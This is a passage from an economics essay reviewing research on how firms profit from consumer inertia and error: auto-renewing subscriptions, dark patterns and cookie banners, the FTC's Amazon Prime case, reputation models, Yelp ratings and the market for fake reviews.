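Subscription firms can earn money from customers who forget to cancel, much as banks earn late fees from customers who forget to pay. A gym, newspaper or streaming service that renews automatically keeps charging until the customer cancels, so it gains from inertia, the tendency to keep an arrangement after it stops being worth its price. One large study finds that inertia roughly doubles what subscribers pay, but another finds that automatic renewal drives many potential subscribers away.

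### What a replaced card reveals

A low cancellation rate could mean that subscribers like the service or that they haven't got around to cancelling. To tell these apart, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, looked at what happens when a payment card expires or goes missing. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. A new card shouldn't change how much anyone enjoys a service, so a jump in cancellations suggests that some subscribers had already stopped wanting it but hadn't cancelled.

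The data came from a large US payment card network and covered about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. The services lost about 2 percent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 percent a month in the two months around a card replacement. The jump appeared at all ten services. The researchers couldn't see whether some people had moved their subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level, so people were still using the replacement card.

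The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022) reports a similar pattern across 1,225 services. Subscriptions were 70 percent more likely to end if a card payment had failed.

To measure the effect of inertia, Einav and colleagues estimated how long people would have stayed subscribed if they had reconsidered every month. In one of their models, a subscriber pays attention each month with probability λ, and then cancels if the service is worth less to them than its price. The estimates of λ average 0.18. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a service takes between five and six months, on average, to notice. For individual services, the estimated average ranges from two months to almost two years.

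In this model, inattention raises revenue by 87 percent on average, with a range from 14 to 230 percent. At the service with the largest gain, subscribers stay for 14 months instead of 4. A second model, in which people pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, gives an average gain of 120 percent. The data can't show which model is right. If the nuisance matters most, having to re-enter a card number may also end some subscriptions that people wanted to keep. Both models assume that people who leave never return, but about a fifth returned during the study, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

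Einav and colleagues report in the published abstract that these frictions "roughly double seller revenues on average, holding fixed initial subscribers". They calculate how much longer inertia keeps people paying after they sign up. An important limit is that the estimate leaves out anyone who noticed that the subscription would renew automatically and decided not to sign up.

### Readers who stay away

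In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) did count those people. In 2018, a large European newspaper showed randomly assigned trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. The subscription then cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month after that. The terms were easy to understand, as 98 of the 101 people who saw the offers in an online test could tell which kind they were seeing.

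Automatic renewal cut the number of newspaper readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent, while charging €0.99 instead of nothing cut it by 9 percent. Because of inertia, the readers offered automatic renewal then had subscription rates 20 to 38 percent higher than the others for several months. The difference disappeared after about a year.

Automatic renewal reduced the total number of subscribers by 23 percent over the trial and the following 20 months. Much of this reduction consists of people who would have subscribed only during the trial. Over just the 20 months after the trial, the reduction was 7 percent. The direction of these results is more certain than their size, since Miller and colleagues' 2023 draft put the fall in total subscribers at 10 percent over two years.

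Many people who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal weren't reading the newspaper. After a two-week trial for €0.99, only about half of the subscribers whose trials had renewed automatically visited the site in the next two weeks, compared with 91 percent of those who had actively renewed. The groups were small, with 85 and 75 subscribers, but the difference is large.

Miller and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of readers are inert, with an 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. Only about 8 percent of these inert readers are naive and expect to cancel on time. The rest foresee the problem and sign up only if the trial is worth the risk.

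The low estimate of naivety depends on the model. In one version that assumes people delay because the trouble of cancelling varies, 77 percent of readers underestimate that trouble, though the margin of error is very wide and the version fits the data less well. The 35 percent fall in sign-ups is better evidence that many readers foresaw the risk, because it comes directly from the experiment.

### How both results can be true

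The two studies have similar results for people who have already subscribed. An average λ of 0.18 means that a subscriber overlooks the decision in 82 percent of months, close to the newspaper's 85 percent. But existing subscribers don't represent everyone who saw the offer. Miller and colleagues estimate that naive readers made up about 4 percent of all readers but as many as 20 percent of the newspaper's automatically renewing subscribers in the first months at full price.

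Suppose that 100 people would take a free trial that ends by itself. Twenty of them like the service and pay 10 a month for a year, which brings in 2,400. The other 80 leave without paying. If the trial renews automatically, sophisticated people stay away. Naive people still sign up, and those who don't like the service pay for six months before they cancel. A naive person then brings in an average of

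0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 60 = 72

Automatic renewal earns more than the trial that ends by itself if at least 34 of the 100 people are naive.

| Naive people out of 100 | Revenue with automatic renewal | Revenue from the same subscribers without inertia | Revenue if the trial ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,440 | 480 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 5,760 | 1,920 | 2,400 |

If the number of initial subscribers is held fixed, inertia triples revenue regardless of how many people are naive. A study of existing subscribers would therefore find the same large gain in all three cases, including the one where automatic renewal costs the firm 960.

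The example exaggerates how many people a firm loses. Some sophisticated readers trust themselves to cancel on time, and others want the paper enough to accept the risk of forgetting. If these readers sign up, automatic renewal can be profitable with fewer naive customers. It can also be profitable if the people who stay away would rarely have bought a full subscription.

This may explain why the newspaper lost subscribers without losing money. Its total revenue stayed higher with automatic renewal throughout, by about 2.5 cents for each reader who saw an offer, compared with average revenue of 29 cents. By month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Miller and colleagues calculate that the newspaper should offer automatic renewal to 79 percent of readers to maximise revenue, but to only 11 percent to maximise subscribers.

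Honest firms are in a better position in the subscription market than in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel market. Hotel guests who know about the parking charge still book the cheap room, because they can avoid the charge by taking a taxi. Readers who know they will forget to cancel can't avoid the renewal charge as easily, so they don't sign up, and a rival can attract them with a trial that ends automatically. Readers who reliably cancel on time are more like the guests who take taxis, since their free trial is partly paid for by people who forget.

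### Why firms still use automatic renewal

The simplest explanation for why firms use automatic renewal is that it is often profitable. The newspaper didn't lose revenue, and other firms may have more naive customers. Readers of a serious newspaper have good reason to think ahead about a charge of €34.99 a month, while someone trying a cheap app may not bother. This is conjecture, because neither study measured how many people avoided the ten services in the card data. Automatic renewal is also convenient for customers who want to keep a service.

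Firms might also misjudge the practice because their tests are too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It cites a report covering 13 organisations, which found that most experiments ran for two weeks or less. It also notes that retention is hard to measure in a test of typical length when customers decide whether to renew only at set intervals, such as every 30 days.

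At the newspaper, a two-week test would have shown automatic renewal losing subscribers. A test of a few months would have shown it raising the subscription rate, and only a test of more than a year would have shown that gain reverse. Stanford Graduate School of Business, in an article about an earlier draft of the study, warns that firms with only a few months of data may wrongly conclude that automatic renewal is best. But the article gives no example of a firm that made this mistake, and automatic renewal might be the best choice for a firm that cares only about revenue.

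Some evidence also suggests that short tests are not to blame. The experts agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. However, two months is too short to catch a reversal that takes a year. Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common in some pricing tests, in changes to content quality and in games that charge so aggressively that players leave.

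An example from Sigerson and colleagues shows how a short test can favour exploitation. Facebook reduced its protections against low-quality content for a random group of users, and the largest effect came from switching off the measures against clickbait and pages built to show adverts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. If Facebook had judged the change after a month, it could have concluded that clickbait was good for business. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may have a similar problem.

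Longer tests can lead a firm to give up such a practice without pressure from regulators. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes how Google studied whether people learn to ignore adverts after seeing poor ones. Because of its findings, the company halved the number of adverts in its mobile search results.

Habit may play a part too. *Are you sure you want to leave us*, a report by the Swedish consumer organisation Sveriges Konsumenter, describes trials that turn into full-price subscriptions as common among newspapers and audiobook providers. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority notes that a widely used payment service once advertised that it helped firms keep customers four to seven times longer than other forms of payment did. Strulov-Shlain told Chicago Booth that subscription businesses focus more on keeping customers than on winning new ones.

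This is decent evidence that firms know how much they gain from customers' inertia. They may overlook the people whom automatic renewal puts off, since someone who never signs up is easy to miss in a customer database, but this is only a guess. Not every firm renews trials automatically. The newspaper's usual trial offer ended by itself and didn't ask for card details.

### Making it easier to leave

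Miller and colleagues suggest that a firm might gain both customers and revenue if it could credibly promise timely reminders and easy cancellation. Customers may doubt such a promise because some firms deliberately obstruct cancellation. A legal requirement could make the promise more believable.

Britain plans to introduce rules in January 2027 that will require firms to give clearer information, send regular reminders and make subscriptions much easier to leave (Mann, 2026, *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*). Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a trial or a long contract renews. The government estimates that people spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want. At the government's average of £14 a month, that is about 9.5 million subscriptions, or 6 percent of the national total. The government argues that the rules will also stop firms with complicated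 exits from undercutting those that already treat customers fairly.

A stronger rule would end a subscription unless the customer chose to renew it. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring this choice every six months would remove 45 to 48 percent of the extra revenue that sellers earn from customers' inertia. Some people would forget to renew and lose services they wanted. The estimate also assumes that prices and the number of initial subscribers stay the same, but sellers might raise prices, and more people might sign up if forgetting to cancel cost them less.

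## Dark patterns in shops, apps and consent banners

Some subscribers keep paying because they forget to cancel, and others because they try to cancel and give up partway. A cancellation process that wears people down is a dark pattern, an interface design that steers, confuses or obstructs users into choices they would not otherwise make. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, gives examples of the main types:

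- **Hidden information:** a page offers a free month and puts the monthly price at the bottom in small grey type.
- **Preselection:** the "accept" option is already ticked when the user arrives.
- **Obstruction:** the only alternative to "Accept and continue" is "Other options", which leads to more screens and a countdown.
- **False urgency:** a message warns that only three trial memberships are left and that the offer ends in 60 seconds, when neither is true.
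- **Nagging:** an app keeps asking a user who turned off location tracking to turn it back on.

In Strahilevitz's classification, hidden information usually involves fraud, but obstruction and nagging rarely or never do. So a law that forbids only lying would miss some of these designs.

### Why the counts differ

Estimates of the share of websites that use dark patterns range from about a tenth to nearly all. In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on 11.1 percent. In 2022 the European Commission reported at least one dark pattern on 97 percent of the most popular sites and apps in Europe.

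Mathur's program searched the text of shopping pages, so it missed tricks that rely on colour or layout and anything that happens after a purchase, such as a difficult cancellation. The Commission's researchers examined 75 sites and apps by hand. They also used a broader definition, which *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes as practices that users perceive as dark patterns. The choice of sites also affects the results, since Mathur's team found these designs more often on popular sites.

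Newer counts are closer to the Commission's. In 2024 an international network of consumer agencies checked 642 sites and apps that sell subscriptions and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76 percent. All these figures count a site with one pushy button the same as a site with a fake countdown and no way to cancel, so they show that the designs are common but not how much harm they do.

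### Mild and aggressive designs

Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri tested how well dark patterns work on a sample resembling American adults who use the internet. They told participants that they were enrolled in a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then charged monthly. In the control group, 11 percent accepted the plan.

A second group had to choose between "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Those who picked "Other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. With this mild design, 26 percent accepted. A third group also faced up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and then a prompt to confirm the refusal. In this group, 42 percent accepted.

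The aggressive design made people angry, and 11 percent of those who saw it quit the survey, compared with 1.5 percent under the mild design. If we count everyone who quit as refusing, acceptance was 37 percent under the aggressive design and 25 percent under the mild one. The mild design had no measurable effect on mood. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious because they more than double sales without driving customers away.

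In a second experiment with 3,777 people, 19.8 percent accepted a plan costing $8.99 a month and 17.3 percent accepted one costing $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Strahilevitz concludes that the design of the offer matters far more than its price. Zac and colleagues suspect instead that participants didn't believe they would have to pay.

A trick question in the same experiment gives clearer evidence that people made mistakes. Half the participants had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third answered yes, which counted as accepting, but only half of them realised they had accepted anything.

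### Who is vulnerable

Zac and colleagues made the payment more realistic. They recruited British adults to review the website of a fictional investment product, then offered them the chance to invest at least £10. Those who accepted went straight to a payment page. The final sample had 2,252 people.

The most effective design made the "reject" button a faint grey, and its effect lasted through to payment. Hard-to-exit offers and wording that shamed people for refusing became less effective once people had to pay. Dark patterns are therefore likely to work best when a company already has the customer's card details, or when the customer provides personal data instead of money and so never sees a payment page.

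The two research teams disagree about who is most at risk. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance of the plan more among people with no more than a high school education (from 7.2 to 17.8 percent) than among graduates (from 17.8 to 22 percent). Zac and colleagues found no such difference by education or income, and only a slightly greater effect of some designs on older people.

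Zac and colleagues think their results support rules that protect everyone. Even if less educated people are at greater risk, the graduates in the American experiment were also affected, so a rule protecting only the less educated would leave out many people who need it.

### Cookie banners

Cookie banners ask visitors whether a website may track them. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) cites earlier research that found obstruction in 78.5 percent of these banners. To measure the effect of obstruction, the researchers had 563 Americans install a browser extension that showed randomly chosen banners. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, then browsed as usual for a week. Where a site offered a choice about cookies, the extension passed on the participant's answer, so the choices had real consequences.

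When the banner showed every option plainly, people browsing normally accepted all cookies in 61 percent of choices and rejected them in 14 percent. Moving the "reject" button behind an extra click lowered rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two thirds. On the assigned sites, rejections fell by 17.8 points from 24 percent. Changes in colour or order moved acceptance by less than four points.

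People also closed the banner without choosing in 22 percent of cases during normal browsing. About half of the participants thought closing it meant rejecting cookies, but American sites usually treat closing it as permission. A site can therefore collect data from people who believe they have refused.

Farronato and colleagues estimate what different rules would be worth to users. They count time spent on banners as a cost, valued at the user's hourly income, and assume that every site has a banner. They divide users into "acceptors", who like the benefits of cookies, "rejectors", who strongly dislike tracking, and "discerners", who are more willing to adjust the settings. The table shows the gain per user per week compared with the usual American banner, which hides the "reject" button and treats closing the banner as acceptance.

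| Rule | All users | Acceptors (45%) | Rejectors (18%) | Discerners (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible, closing means reject | $0.55 | −$0.03 | $3.54 | −$0.15 |
| All options visible, closing means accept | $0.62 | $0.23 | $2.51 | $0.20 |
| The same, and users know what closing means | $0.86 | $0.41 | $3.23 | $0.30 |
| One choice in the browser for all sites | $4.60 | $4.25 | $7.66 | $3.58 |

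Obstruction mostly harms the minority who dislike tracking. For everyone else, the bigger burden is having to answer banners at all. Answering a banner takes 7.34 seconds on average, and participants visited 53 sites a week, which adds up to six and a half minutes a week. A law that makes each site ask for consent can therefore waste more of people's time than a ban on obstruction would save.

These estimates assume that people's choices broadly reflect what they want. Participants seemed to understand the basic trade-off, and fewer than 4 percent said they were unsure what cookies do. But someone who knows that cookies track them may still not know where the data goes.

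### Whether motivated users can protect themselves

Dark patterns can lead people to give up private information even when they are trying to protect it, contrary to sceptics of regulation who argue that people who care about privacy will choose the right settings. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose privacy settings on a video-streaming website. They told participants to protect their privacy as much as possible and made sure that they understood the goal. Obstruction, preselection and confusing wording still led many of them to give up private information, and nagging was also effective on its own.

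This is strong evidence of error, because participants had a clear goal and failed to reach it. Still, when participants could see an option that stopped the site from selling their data, a large majority used it, and a substantial minority got past dark patterns to do so. This is compatible with most people accepting tracking in the cookie experiment, because people can reasonably let a familiar site use cookies but refuse to let it sell their data to other companies.

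### Testing for harm

A design that changes people's choices isn't necessarily harmful, since a clear label can also change what people buy. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues argue that regulators too often treat a design's effectiveness as proof of manipulation. They propose testing whether the design leads people to choose something worse by their own standard.

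The test first establishes how much a feature is worth to someone, M, and then offers two versions of a product, one with the feature at an extra price p. The person chooses inconsistently if they pay for the feature when M is less than p, or go without it when M is greater than p. A design fails the test if

share of inconsistent choices with the design > share with a neutral page

For example, suppose that 70 of 100 customers would be better off with a new plan, but only 20 of them switch. The other 50 make a mistake by keeping their old plan. If the company preselects the new plan, 60 of the 70 might end up with it, along with 20 of the 30 customers it doesn't suit. The number of people on the new plan rises from 20 to 80, which looks like manipulation, but the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 30.

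Bogliacino and colleagues tried the test on 7,430 people in six European countries, as part of the same Commission project that produced the 97 percent figure. Participants stated how much data protection was worth to them, then chose between two entertainment packages. One package sold their data in return for a discount €2.50 smaller than the value they had stated, so someone who valued data protection at €4 could give it up for a discount of €1.50. Participants earned more if their choice matched their stated value.

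With a neutral page, 38 percent of participants chose inconsistently. Dark patterns raised this to 47 percent on average, and hiding the data terms behind three dots had the largest effect, at 12 percentage points. Asking people to confirm their choice afterwards made no significant difference. When participants had to hurry, 45 percent chose inconsistently even with the neutral page, and dark patterns raised this to 51 percent.

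In a second experiment, the researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection, so nobody could misstate it. Hiding the terms raised the share of choices inconsistent with that value from 36 to 79 percent. A page with emotional wording and a coloured button raised inconsistent choices by 18 points when it promoted the worse package and lowered them by 15 points when it promoted the better one. Both versions would have failed a test based only on whether a design changes people's choices.

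The transaction test suits mistakes about prices and terms better than it suits urges. It also adds up gains and losses across customers. The preselected plan in the example therefore passes, even though it pushes 20 people into a plan that is wrong for them and the company could be exploiting those 20.

### Amazon Prime

Amazon's Prime membership offers faster delivery, streaming and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company, accusing it of enrolling people without their consent and making it hard to leave. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), shoppers checking out had to get past a page with a large orange button offering free two-day shipping. Clicking it enrolled them in Prime. To refuse, they had to find a much less prominent link.

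Amazon called its process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* quotes the lawsuit's description of it as a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process, whereas joining took one or two clicks. The article also cites an Insider report, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced the process.

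The complaint describes in unusual detail why a company might keep such designs. Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers, and the FTC alleged that managers knew many people had signed up by accident. One employee complained that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for". The FTC also alleged that a senior executive told staff not to fix the problem unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. According to an internal memo, clarifying enrolment would cause a "shock" to business performance, and in December 2020 executives reversed changes that would have helped.

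In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC also required a clear button for declining Prime and required cancelling to be as simple as joining. Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). The complaint's claims about what executives knew therefore remain allegations, although they draw on the company's own documents.

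By September 2026 Amazon had refunded more than $845 million. According to the FTC, a revised order raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 per customer, and payments will continue until April 2027. Customers qualify only if they used no more than 20 Prime benefits in a year, a rough test for whether they didn't want the membership.

Prime brought in about $25 billion a year in fees when the FTC filed its complaint, so the settlement equals about five weeks of revenue from those fees. Amazon used the designs for years. Whether they were profitable overall depends on how many members they added, a figure the public version of the complaint doesn't include.

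### Rules in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. The FTC adopted one, the "click-to-cancel" rule, in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the ruling brought back a much narrower rule from 1973.

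The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the proposal contains no draft text, and the FTC is asking whether a new rule is needed at all. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying that automatic renewal can save customers trouble and prevent interruptions in service. In the meantime, the FTC relies on older laws, including the one it used against Amazon, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

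The European Union's Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms. Other sellers fall under an older directive on unfair commercial practices. The test there is whether a practice would lead an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to deal with dark patterns more broadly. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so it will not bind any company for some time.

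### Whether rivals drop these designs or copy them

There is little direct evidence on whether competition makes dark patterns more or less common. The studies above measure how users respond to a design, but they don't examine how companies respond to each other. Users' responses do, however, affect how much a company can gain by being honest.

Customers' anger probably limits the use of the most aggressive designs. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, moving from the mild to the aggressive design would add 12 acceptances per 100 people but drive about 10 more people away, which might not be worthwhile for a shop that depends on repeat customers. The mild design more than doubled acceptances and drove almost nobody away, so a company that gave it up would lose sales and gain little goodwill.

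Dark patterns are also easy to copy. Mathur's team identified 22 companies that supply them to shops ready-made. Because companies routinely compare versions of a page and keep whichever sells more, they can adopt a dark pattern without anyone intending to deceive.

Cookie banners create a further problem for honest sites, like that of Gabaix and Laibson's honest hotel. Visitors see the banner only after they have chosen the site, so a site with a fair banner loses data without attracting more visitors. Farronato and colleagues found that obstruction works about as well on obscure sites as on popular ones, so small sites have the same incentive to use it as large ones.

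Competition among browsers has produced a remedy. Firefox and Brave let users make one choice about tracking, which the browser then sends automatically to every site. In the cookie study, 62 percent of participants preferred such a tool to choosing site by site. But a browser can't make sites honor the request. An earlier signal, "Do Not Track", relied on websites to comply voluntarily, and it failed. Twelve American states now require companies to respect the newer signal.

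## Reviews and repeat purchase in online marketplaces

A shop that misleads a customer may make one sale but lose all later sales to that customer. If the customer writes a review, the shop also loses other potential customers. Many economists would answer Akerlof and Shiller that honesty is more profitable than exploitation because firms that exploit their customers lose them.

Without repeat business, competition can make sellers less honest. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) reports a laboratory game in which a seller knew whether a product was good or bad and sent the buyer a message about it. Selling a good product earned each side 10, while selling a bad one earned the seller 21 and the buyer nothing. Sellers with bad products lied more often when they had a competitor. Buyers trusted the messages about as much as before, so they bought bad products more often and earned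 less on average.

### How much a reputation must be worth

A seller who can pass off a poor product as a good one has to weigh a one-time gain against the profit from future sales. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, show that the seller stays honest only if the future profit, discounted to its value today, is larger. They assume that every buyer hears about any cheating at once and never buys from that seller again. Even then, sellers always cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, because they have no future profit to lose.

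Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, works out how high the price must be. Let p be the price, c the cost of making a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product the law allows, and r the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. An honest seller earns p − c on every sale, while a cheat earns p − c₀ once and leaves the market. Honesty pays when

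(1 + r)/r × (p − c) ≥ p − c₀

which simplifies to

p ≥ c + r × (c − c₀)

Suppose a good phone charger costs 20 to make, a poor one costs 10, customers buy one a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. The price must then be at least 20.50 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, an honest seller earns 0.50 a year, which is worth 10.50 today, the same as a cheat would gain by selling one poor charger as a good one. At 20.40, a seller would make 10.40 by cheating and only 8.40 by staying honest.

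Free entry doesn't compete away the extra 0.50. Buyers have no reason to trust a new seller, who must at first accept only 10 for a charger that costs 20. This loss of 10 equals the present value of earning 0.50 a year starting next year. Honest sellers can therefore survive in a competitive market, contrary to the last step of Akerlof and Shiller's argument.

Reputation works less well for things people rarely buy. If customers replace the product only every ten years, the interest rate between sales is about 63 percent and the price must be at least 26.30. A legal minimum standard helps by reducing the gain from cheating. If the law banned chargers that cost less than 15 to make, the premium on a charger bought every year would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Shapiro notes that these standards also remove cheap products that some people prefer.

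### What buyers can learn

Economists distinguish three kinds of product quality by when buyers can judge them:

- **Search qualities** are visible before purchase, like the colour of a shirt.
- **Experience qualities** become clear with use, like whether the colour survives the wash.
- **Credence qualities** stay hidden even after use, like whether a vitamin pill does any good.

A seller's reputation matters most for experience qualities, which buyers can judge only by using the product, because people who have used it can punish a bad seller and warn others. Buyers don't need reputation to judge search qualities, which they can check before buying.

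Shapiro's model also shows why reputation fails for credence qualities. If buyers discover the true quality of a product only with probability d, the condition becomes

p ≥ c + (r/d) × (c − c₀)

If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the charger must sell for at least 25. If the chance is one in a hundred, it must sell for at least 70, and few people would pay that for a charger that costs 20 to make. If buyers never find out, no price is high enough. Shapiro gives safety as an example of a feature that is hard to judge even after purchase. A charger with poor insulation may work perfectly for years and collect excellent reviews, so buyers need a testing laboratory or a regulator to check it.

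### What a star is worth

Restaurant food is mostly an experience good, and the review site Yelp lets diners learn from other people's experience. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) measures how ratings affect restaurants' revenue, using data from Washington State's tax department. Yelp rounds the average ratings it displays to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.26 shows half a star more than one averaging 3.24. Restaurants just above and just below a rounding threshold should be almost equally good, so a jump in revenue there must come from the displayed rating.

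An extra Yelp star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent, based on data covering all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). Only independent restaurants gained, probably because diners already knew what to expect from a chain. Chains also lost market share as Yelp spread. Using a similar method, Anderson and Magruder found in *Learning from the Crowd* (2012) that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often.

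These studies are strong evidence that ratings affect where people eat. They don't show whether restaurants improved their food in response, and a restaurant can also raise its rating by faking reviews.

### Buying five stars

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines how Amazon sellers buy fake reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants searched private Facebook groups and found about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. A reviewer bought the product, left a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also paid reviewers extra, $6.24 on average.

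A fake review costs the seller mostly what the product costs to make, plus tax and fees. Sherry He and colleagues compare two products that sell for $25, a worse one that costs $15 to make and a better one that costs $20. For the worse product, a fake review costs about $19.40 and each genuine sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. For the better product, a fake review costs about $24.40 and each sale earns $3, so it takes 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for sellers of worse products, even though reputation is supposed to reward quality.

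Average ratings rose by about a tenth of a star in the first two weeks after sellers started buying reviews and fell back within a month. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Sellers often cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so these changes alone don't prove that the reviews worked. But in March 2020 Amazon deleted many reviews, at about the time that the sellers of 74 of the products started buying them. Products whose sellers bought reviews at other times rose significantly in Amazon's sales ranking compared with these 74.

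The study found little support for some theorists' argument that fake reviews could work like advertising, helping good new products attract their first customers. After sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their sellers began buying reviews, more than 20 percent of ratings were one star two months after the buying stopped. Some of those reviewers may have been trying to correct an inflated average, but good products should not have drawn so many complaints.

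These sellers' reputations did eventually suffer, but often too late to matter. Amazon deleted about 43 percent of the products' reviews, on average more than 100 days after they appeared, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, which fits Klein and Leffler's view that firms with more future profit to lose are less likely to cheat.

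### Who pays for fake reviews

Estimates of the harm from fake reviews vary widely. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 people in Britain choose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Fake reviews led people to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents per dollar spent. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44 percent.

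*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) modelled the Amazon marketplace and found a net loss from fake reviews of only about 24 cents per purchase, or 1 percent of the median price. This estimate is lower partly because the model allows prices to change. When shoppers distrust ratings, good products stand out less and have to compete more on price. The typical honest seller cut its price by 6 cents, while the typical seller with fake reviews raised its price by 23 cents. Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them.

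A marketplace seems to have a strong incentive to protect its reputation, but its sellers have less incentive to protect it. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that eBay buyers who had a bad experience with one seller often left the site. The bad seller therefore bore only part of the loss, and honest sellers bore some of the rest. In an experiment, eBay moved better sellers up the search results for randomly chosen buyers, and those buyers were more likely to come back.

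A marketplace can still lose money by removing fake reviews, because it earns a commission on the sales they produce. In their 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated fake reviews and everyone knew it. In the 2025 version, they conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but still find that its incentive to police them is limited. According to UCLA Anderson Review, quietly deleting fake reviews is the worst policy for revenue in the short run, because the marketplace loses sales without gaining any trust. The marketplace would earn the most by persuading shoppers that it polices reviews strictly while removing only enough fake ones to be believed.

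### AI-written reviews and the law

AI can now write a convincing review for almost nothing. This may save sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon less than one might expect, because their main expense in the market that He and colleagues studied was giving away the product. AI-written reviews probably matter more on sites where people can post a review without buying anything.

AI may also make existing fake reviews more influential. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that the automatic summaries on Amazon's product pages give fake reviews too much weight. It compares products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have fake reviews, with products that a review-checking service rates as suspicious, though a low rating is only a rough sign of fake reviews.

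In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against fake reviews. The rule also bans suppressing negative reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*). The FTC first enforced it in December 2025 by sending warning letters to ten companies (Crowell & Moring, *Keeping it Real*, 2025). In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the rule and other laws (Inside Privacy, *Consumer Reviews Rule*).

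The FTC has been more lenient towards Rytr, a company whose AI writing tools included one for generating customer reviews. It acted against Rytr in 2024 but later reopened the settled case and cancelled the order, which DLA Piper (2025) calls an "exceptionally rare move".

If a fake review earns a seller $10, even a 1 in 5,000 chance of the full penalty should make it unprofitable. But the penalty deters only sellers whom American authorities can reach. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products they studied, and 84 percent of those products came from sellers in China.

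### When the seller learns about the buyer

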